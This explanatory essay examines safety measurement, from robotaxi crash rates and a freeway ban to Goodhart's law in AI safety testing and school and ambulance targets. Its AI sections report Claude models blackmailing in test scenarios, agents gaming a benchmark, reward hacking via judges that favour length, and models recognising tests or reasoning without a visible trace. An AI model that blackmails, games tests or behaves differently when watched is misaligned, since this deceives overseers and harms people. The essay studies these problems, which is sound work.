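- **Immobilizations:** cases in which a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to intervene.
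- **Hard braking:** a record of sudden stops.
- **Collisions and mileage:** broader crash reports than before, along with the miles traveled.
- **A safety case:** a description of the company's structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

The companies had wanted part of this change. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says that commenters asked to replace disengagement reports with system failure reports, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine takeovers. The narrower category no longer penalizes a driver who takes over just to be careful. But companies keep some of their old discretion because they still have to judge whether a takeover followed a malfunction. If a driver grabs the wheel because the car is passing close to a pedestrian, one company might report a system failure while another might call it caution.

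The rules also require a company to complete 50,000 miles of testing with cars, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, before it moves from tests with a driver to driverless tests, and again before it moves to commercial service. Easy miles could help a company meet this requirement too, although it must also present its safety case. If the DMV publishes both mileage and system failures, reporters could divide one by the other to make a new league table.

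## Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the time California stopped collecting disengagement reports, public debate had largely moved to a better measure, the number of crashes per million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, compared with the rate for human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. This measure counts crashes instead of test drivers' decisions, so a company can't improve it by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

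Waymo publishes the best-known comparison. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company says they had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers |
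|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |

The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its count of the crashes avoided. The 95% reduction is based on only about three crashes. A fleet with a long-run average of almost nine, a reduction of about 85%, could have had only three by chance. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report, and some reports arrive late. With three more serious crashes, the reduction would still be 90%.

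### How the human rate is built

Researchers estimate the human rate from police crash records and official traffic estimates. Waymo uses data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and divides the number of vehicles in crashes by miles driven.

A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is with the crash rate per human driver. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with crashes per mile of traffic would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

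Waymo next adjusts for where in a city its cars drive:

*human rate = the sum, over all areas, of Waymo's share of miles in the area × the human crash rate there*

In a hypothetical city, people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, they average 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, the average people would have with that mix of driving. If the fleet had three crashes per million miles, it would look slightly worse than people under the first figure and 38% better under the second.

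Police records also miss many crashes. Waymo therefore divides the recorded human injury-crash rate by 0.68, based on a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The estimate is national and may not fit every city. Waymo does not correct the human rates of airbag-deployment or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

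Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages, and crash rates are higher late at night. The human rate also includes drunk drivers and old cars, though the age of the cars does not seem to explain much of the gap. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the robotaxis had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021.

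### What people and companies report

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), drivers generally must report to police only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and about half of all crashes go unreported. Until 2025, self-driving companies had to report even incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. These companies also face greater consequences for not reporting a crash, and a light bump can break their cars' expensive sensors.

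Comparing the raw crash reports would make robotaxis look much more dangerous than they are. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph.

The IIHS researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 159 of the remaining 736 crashes, or 22%, to the police. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Driverless Waymo cars were in 64 of the 159 crashes over about 50 million miles, a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers.

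This filter involves judgment, as the companies' definitions of a disengagement did, so other researchers might have kept a different number of crashes. But IIHS has no robotaxis to promote, and it applied the same standard to every company.

| City | IIHS: crashes people would normally report, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
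| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All cities in the study | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

The Austin result comes from a small sample, because Waymo began limited service there only in 2024. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that the difference between cities may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

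The two columns also measure crashes of different severity. Minor crashes are the most common, so they dominate any total, and a driverless car could have far fewer of them than human drivers do while injuring as many people. When IIHS looked only at injury crashes, it found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is good evidence that the reduction is real, although both studies depend on mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplies. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

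Neither study considers who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's data are consistent with this. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes.

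### How many miles are enough

Deaths are the most serious outcome and also the hardest to compare, because they are so rare. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without killing anyone to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For 95% confidence, the calculation is

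*miles = −ln(0.05) ÷ deaths per mile = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million*

At the human death rate, a fleet that drove 275 million miles would have three deaths on average, and only a 5% chance of having none. If it had none, its death rate would therefore probably be no higher than the human rate.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June, just short of this figure, and they drive millions more every week. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Deaths in crashes caused by somebody else count too, because the human rate includes them. Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries because it says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. RAND's human rate also covers freeways, trucks and motorcycles nationwide, so it is a poor match for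 a taxi service on city streets.

Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers can take much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, and 11 billion to show reliably that a fleet's rate was 20% lower than the human rate. Showing a larger improvement would take fewer miles.

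"Driving to Safety" estimated that a fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years of continuous driving to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now has thousands of cars, so distance is less of an obstacle. But the paper's main conclusion, that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them, still holds. Waymo collected its evidence by running driverless cars among the public. Its total mileage also combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the latest version or about a kind of road the cars have only just started to use.

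### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* reported the launch and the company's claim of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That comparison covered surface streets. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that a Waymo engineering director said crashes on freeways are more severe and construction there can be different.

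*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which the company's cars drove into construction areas. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, seven cars entered lanes under construction on a single day by driving between the cones. The software had either failed to recognize the construction or given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

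Waymo stopped its freeway service, decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and updated their software. It began returning to freeways on June 25. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported.

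On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway rides in other states too. On November 19 it filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes but did not yet have a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of vehicles at 4,488.

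Waymo's published crash rates could not have revealed this hazard, because they leave out freeways. Including freeways would not have revealed it either, because driving into a construction zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crashes, which lowers the rate. If a fleet had 67 injury crashes over 100 million miles on city streets and then drove five million freeway miles without a crash, its rate would fall from 0.67 to 0.64 per million miles, however many construction zones it had entered.

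A short run without crashes is also weak evidence that driving into construction zones is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each entry had a one-in-200 chance of killing a worker. The 16 entries in the recall filing and on November 5 would then have had a 92% chance of killing nobody. If those entries occurred over 100 million miles of driving, the expected number of deaths would be 0.08, about 7% of the human rate that RAND used. This would hardly change the average death rate, but almost all of the added risk would fall on road workers.

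Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who criticized the disengagement reports, has made a similar argument for years. He accepts that self-driving cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but argues that companies also should not shift risk onto a vulnerable group, and that fewer crashes elsewhere do not excuse driving that would be negligent in a person. By this standard, repeatedly driving at speed into places where people are working is a safety failure even if nobody gets hurt.

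Waymo similarly states on its page that its crash comparison does not establish whether the cars are safe enough, and that it decides this before release through its safety case. The freeway incidents suggest that this process also missed something, since Waymo put the cars back on the freeways after a fix that did not fully work.

Still, the freeway ban gives no reason to reject the results from city streets. The DMV let Waymo continue there, where it provides more than half a million trips a week. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled last year as the fleet grew, but that the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles fell. Keeping a safer car off the road also leads to crashes that could have been avoided. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that deploying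 self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That argument is weaker for freeways, because nobody has published a comparable crash rate for Waymo's cars there.

A crash rate compared with human drivers is much better evidence of safety than miles per disengagement, but it reveals problems only after crashes happen, and it misses some kinds of harm. In October 2025, a Waymo car that was not approved for freeways took a wrong route and stopped in a lane of US 101. According to Understanding AI, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. Excluding untouched vehicles is fair to both sides, since police records don't count them when people are driving either,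 but it leaves out a danger that matters for cars that tend to stop in situations they can't handle.

A leading indicator for the freeway problem would be the share of construction zones the cars handle correctly with each software version. Regulators could track how the cars respond to school buses in the same way. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped buses, but federal investigators are now examining whether the update worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

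## What happens when developers work towards the score

A robotaxi company mostly has to prevent crashes to lower its crash rate, but a chatbot developer has more ways to raise a model's refusal rate. It can teach the model to recognize dangerous requests in general, which makes the model safer, or to recognize requests that resemble the test, which may change little else.

Economists and social scientists described this problem decades ago. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1979 that the damage can go beyond the number. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, he argued, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The best-known wording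 of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version drops Goodhart's "tend to" and is probably too strong, since some targets stay informative for years.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law. The regressional form is the simplest and appears even if nobody tries to influence the test. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

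Suppose, similarly, that a model's safety score is its true safety plus an error, such as luck in which prompts the test contains. Safety and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve across models. If everything is measured from the average,

*expected safety = score × variance of safety ÷ (variance of safety + variance of error)*

When the two variances are equal, a model that scores two units above average should be only 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1 unit above average in safety, with the other unit due to luck.

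The overstatement grows with the number of versions a developer can choose from. Let one unit be the standard deviation of true safety. A company that tests ten versions of a model and releases the top scorer can expect a score about 2.2 units above average, but only 1.1 units of extra safety. With 100 versions, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. Testing more versions still gives the company a safer model, so the score remains useful even though it overstates the model's safety. Anyone who knows how large the errors are can also correct for them, which is why *Embedded Agency* considers this form the easiest to deal with.

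The effect can be much worse with other kinds of error. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), it stays weak if the errors follow a bell curve. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme differences in the goal itself, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result. A loophole in a test could produce errors this large. Suppose a trick adds ten units to the scores of ten out of 1,000 models without making them safer. The other 990 will rarely score above five, so those ten will almost certainly take the top ten places. A buyer who chose one of them would do no better than one who picked a model at random.

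In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The same may be true of refusal rates. Among models that refuse between 50% and 90% of harmful requests, the ones that refuse more may well be safer. But a developer that pushes the rate to 100% could end up with a model that won't tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

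In the causal form, a developer changes something that usually accompanies safety but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbot training. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an automated judge may learn to reward length, and the chatbot then learns to write longer answers that are no better. If a judge learned to reward safety warnings in the same way, a model could improve its score by adding a warning to instructions it should have refused to give.

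The adversarial form involves someone whose goals differ from the tester's. For instance, a company that writes its own questions for China's chatbot assessment has a reason to choose easy ones. The AI model can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, but expected that later ones might. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack were trying to score well on a test.

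These categories are easy to apply too freely. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call them "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". A suspiciously high score does not show whether luck, a loophole or deliberate manipulation produced it, and each needs a different remedy. Adding questions to a test reduces the effect of luck, for example, but a loophole can remain however many are added.

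### England's eight-minute ambulance target

In a well-documented case from English ambulance services, people manipulated a measure while also improving what it measured. From 1996 the services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, which most missed for years. In 2002 the government began publicly rating each service from zero to three stars, based partly on this target. A service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive risked losing their job.

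Reported performance improved quickly, from three of 32 services meeting the target in the year to March 2001 to 26 of 31 four years later. But Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, show that some services recorded a spike in responses at eight minutes. Normally the number of responses falls gradually from one minute to the next, so the spike strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. The government's health inspectorate found such "corrections" in about a third of the services.

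Services could also decide which calls to count. Some classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%, and they started timing their responses at different moments. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues changed a call's category to suit the response time, although the inspectorate found hard evidence of this only once. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real.

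*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) was more favorable. It cites the inspectorate's estimate that even the largest corrections to recorded times added at most 6% to a service's performance, while performance had risen by up to 20%. Wales had the same target but no star ratings, and its ambulances still reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. Much of England's gain was therefore probably real. However, the estimate covers only altered times, and Bevan and Hamblin are more worried about the inconsistent ways calls were categorized and timed.

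Response time is also an imperfect measure of lives saved. A study of cardiac arrests in Scotland found that 6% of patients whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes survived to leave the hospital. The researchers estimated that 8% would have survived if ambulances had arrived within eight minutes, and 10% within five. Faster responses therefore save lives, but there is no sharp change at eight minutes. Ambulance staff still told the inspectorate that saving a patient after 8.01 minutes counted as a failure. Bevan and Hamblin recommend also recording how often crews restart a patient's heart. If response times improved but this figure did not, inspectors would know to look more closely.

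The manipulation continued after the inspectorate exposed it. In Wiltshire, whose service had been one of the worst offenders, control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Services also found a legal but wasteful way to improve their response times. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, call handlers often sent several vehicles to the same emergency, and one in four vehicles was called off before it arrived.

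### Training Claude against a blackmail test

Anthropic's efforts to stop its models from blackmailing people provide some of the best evidence from AI. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude Opus 4's blackmail in the 2025 experiments mainly to a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. The model had learned how to respond to a user but had little practice at behaving well while it used tools and acted on its own.

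The researchers compared several ways of closing the gap. They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, extra training and tested it in three kinds of fictional scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They also ran an automated audit for a broader range of misbehavior.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on cases like the test. They generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted the temptation. Training on these examples helped surprisingly little, but the results were much better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning.

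| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

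In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks it through with them. One user, a security engineer for a power grid, asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to do more without human approval. The AI discusses the risks, suggests alternatives and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Although these conversations look nothing like the test, they worked as well as 28 times as much text about cases that did resemble it.

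The two models scored nearly the same on the test. In the separate audit, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. A developer that looked only at the three scenarios would have thought the two models equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues add that training on the test is risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem.

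Training on advice about this subject helped little unless Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs, hardly better than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they cover only blackmail and the researchers started from a model with less training. In another experiment, with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behavior.

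Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on cases like the test. Both had blackmail rates at or near zero, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. It also says that the company's audits cannot rule out other situations in which a model would do something catastrophic.

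This evidence counts against both judging a model by its score alone and dismissing every improvement as test preparation. The blackmail test revealed a real gap in Claude's training, and some of the methods that improved the score also improved behavior the test did not cover. To distinguish these methods from those that improved only the score, researchers needed a second measure that they had not trained on.

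It is less clear how far such training carries over in general. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports mostly negative early results. OpenAI trained one version of a model on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about badly behaved AI. The two did about equally well on realistic chat and agent tests. The documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. The benefit may have lasted in Anthropic's case because its later training rewarded harmless behavior, but the companies also used different models and documents.

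Anthropic's own researchers have also become cautious. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026), writing for the team that studies Claude's inner workings, warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### Leaked questions and recognizable tests

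A model may also do well because it has seen the questions before. Benchmark questions and discussions of them circulate online, and developers can include them in training data by accident. Suppose a model would pass 80% of a benchmark's tasks if all were new to it, but 20% of the tasks have leaked and it passes all of those. Its score will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%. The extra four points could move it up several places in a close ranking, although it is no safer.

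Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Newer models' training data may include text about the scenario, so their perfect scores are harder to interpret.

Test makers can keep questions private or replace them regularly. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen some of the public ones or trained on close copies. But outsiders can't check whether private questions are any good. And even a developer that never sees a question will still get a flattering result through selection if it submits 100 versions of a model and releases the top scorer.

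Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a score may reflect how a model behaves in tests rather than in ordinary use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by an interpretability researcher, attributes Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% result on Anthropic's misalignment tests to the model realizing it was being tested. This is compatible with the narrow-training explanation, since a model that has practiced on thousands of artificial dilemmas may easily spot another.

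Testers can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it recognizes the test, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like this could recognize a test without leaving any written trace.

A model that recognizes a test can also look less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, perhaps because they had misjudged what the test was for. The test was still useful for comparing them, because models with better scores tended to behave better in real use.

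## Why unmeasured safety work loses effort

A developer can honestly raise its safety benchmark score and still make its product more dangerous if it moves engineers off safety work that nobody measures. Economists had a theory of this kind of crowding out long before anyone tested chatbots for safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could reward good results. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. In another example, a factory worker whose pay depends on output produces more items but takes poor care of the machines. In jobs like these, a bonus changes how people divide their attention as well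 as how hard they work.

### A model with two kinds of work

A simple version of the theory can describe an AI developer that does two kinds of safety work. It does *x* units of measured work, such as training its model to refuse harmful requests, and *y* units of unmeasured work, such as looking for new ways in which its agents could go wrong. The developer values each unit at 1 for its own sake, because it doesn't want its product to hurt people. It also earns a bonus *b* for each unit of measured work, in the form of sales or good press. The cost of the work is

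*cost = (x² + y² + 2kxy) / 2*

The number *k* measures how doing more of one kind of work changes the cost of the other. It is positive if the other becomes more expensive because both need the same engineers, computers or managers' time. It is zero if the cost doesn't change, and negative if the other becomes cheaper, for example because both can use the same testing software.

The developer adds each kind of work until another unit would cost more than it is worth. This gives two equations, *x + ky = 1 + b* and *y + kx = 1*, with the solution

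*x = (1 + b − k) / (1 − k²)* and *y = (1 − k − kb) / (1 − k²)*

| k | Bonus | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 6.00 |

When *k* is 0.5, a bonus of 1 raises total effort by half and ends the unmeasured work. Someone who saw only the developer's total spending on safety would think the developer had become more careful. When *k* is zero, the same bonus does not reduce the unmeasured work, and when *k* is negative, the unmeasured work increases too. Crowding out depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people and money.

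The more the measured and unmeasured work compete for effort, the smaller the bonus that ends the unmeasured work. In this model, that work stops when the bonus *b* reaches 1/*k* − 1, which is 4 if *k* is 0.2 but only 0.25 if *k* is 0.8. If *k* is 1, effort is completely interchangeable and any bonus is enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume interchangeable effort in much of their paper, which helps to explain why they often find that a fixed wage is best. In one of their examples, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the homeowner should offer no bonus for speed if a careless job is worthless.

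With less extreme assumptions, a bonus can still be worthwhile. Suppose the public gains *B₁* from each unit of measured work and *B₂* from each unit of unmeasured work, on top of what the developer itself values. If the score is accurate, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives a best bonus of

*b = B₁ − kB₂*

If both gains are 1 and *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If the unmeasured work is worth twice as much to the public, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth more than that, the public would benefit from discouraging the measured work. When *k* is negative, the bonus should be larger than the measured work alone would justify. It may therefore be worth rewarding even a narrow score, but the right reward depends on the value of work that nobody measures.

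Employers can also reduce the competition between tasks by giving them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that one person should do the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another should do the rest. An AI developer could give one team targets for its test scores and another a fixed budget to look for unexpected problems. This would protect the second team's time, although managers could still cut its budget to help the first.

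We cannot use the model to find the value of *k* for a real developer. Anthropic found that training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas improved its behavior both on the company's test and in a broader audit, which is the same effect as a negative *k*. A team with a week left before a release, however, probably has to choose between the two kinds of work.

### Optimizing a score that leaves something out

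*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that designing a goal for an AI system is like designing a bonus for an employee. In both cases, someone has to reward a partial description of what they want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens if a system keeps improving a score based on such a description for as long as it can.

The paper's example is a system that chooses what people see online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they measure only the first two because the others are harder to assess. The system's true value is the sum of all four. People's attention is limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. The table shows this example with invented starting values.

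| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Someone who checked the system partway through would find that optimizing the score had worked well.

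Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be much larger. Their theorem assumes that people want more of every attribute, but that limited resources eventually force trade-offs between attributes. The system maximizes a fixed score that rewards some attributes and ignores at least one. The trade-offs must also eventually become severe enough that pushing any attribute to an extreme is either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, for any chosen level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set.

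Under these assumptions, the system will eventually push people below any level of well-being we choose, if an ignored attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the score includes and however the system optimizes it. The theorem assumes that cutting an ignored attribute always frees resources for the others. In the example above, this is true only until diversity and well-being reach zero. The damage stops at zero because a negative value has a positive square, so going lower would leave less room for revenue and engagement.

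The limit on resources has the same role as a positive *k*, so the theorem assumes the competition that Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as an open question. A real company also differs from this system, which never stops optimizing, because its employees may care about unmeasured work, its customers can complain, and its managers usually stop paying for a higher score once the benefit gets small. The theorem is a good reason to avoid optimizing a fixed score without limit, but it doesn't show how much unmeasured work an ordinary company will neglect.

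There are also ways to avoid the loss. If the system can leave the ignored attributes exactly as they were, every gain in the score is a real gain. Or people can keep replacing the score with one that rewards whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this also improves outcomes, provided that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the score. A benchmark's makers could apply this method by adding neglected hazards every few months, but they would first have to notice what developers were neglecting.

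A score can also fail by giving a little credit for the wrong thing. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can either reach its real goal, which brings a large reward followed by a long wait, or stay at an intermediate step and keep collecting a small reward. Staying brings more reward on average, so the agent never reaches the goal. Similarly, a company that earned credit for every safety test it ran might keep running tests and never fix the problems it found.

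### American schools after 2002

Schools are a good test of the theory because a school week has limited hours. President George W. Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act in January 2002. It required annual tests in reading and math from third to eighth grade and once in high school, with sanctions for schools that missed their targets (CBS News, *Schools Boost Focus On Math And Reading*).

The Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, surveyed 349 school districts in the winter of 2006–07. In a first report in July 2007, it found that 62% of districts had increased the time elementary schools spent on English or math since the law took effect, and that 44% had also cut time for other subjects, lunch or recess. The last column of the table is calculated from figures in its more detailed 2008 report, *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools*, and assumes that the remaining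 districts changed nothing.

| Subject or period | Districts reporting the change | Average change in those districts, minutes per week | Average over all districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | +141 | +82 |
| Math | 45% | +89 | +40 |
| Social studies | 36% | −76 | −27 |
| Science | 28% | −75 | −21 |
| Recess | 20% | −50 | −10 |
| Art and music | 16% | −57 | −9 |
| Physical education | 9% | −40 | −4 |

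Districts that cut science time reduced it by a third on average, from 226 minutes a week to 152. Jack Jennings, the center's president, told CBS News that "what schools are held accountable for is what they put the emphasis on".

But the survey relied on officials' memories of how schools had used their time five years earlier. It also had no comparison group, so schools might have moved toward reading and math even without the law. The reported increases also add up to far more than the reported cuts, so some schools may have lengthened the day or some officials may have overstated the increases.

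Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, dealt with both problems. Some states already had similar rules before 2002, so the law changed less for them. The researchers compared how far these states and the rest departed from their earlier trends. Their data came from national surveys between 1994 and 2008 that asked teachers how many hours they currently spent on each subject.

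They found that the law raised English and math's share of teaching time in the four main subjects by 3.6 percentage points, from about 74%. Science lost 1.7 points and social studies lost 1.9, while the total time for the four subjects did not change detectably. In a typical week of nearly 22 hours, that is about 22 minutes less science and 25 minutes less social studies, or roughly a seventh of each subject's time. The survey's averages over all districts were almost the same, at 21 and 27 minutes, although the two studies measured somewhat different things. The estimate for science is also less certain than the one for social studies.

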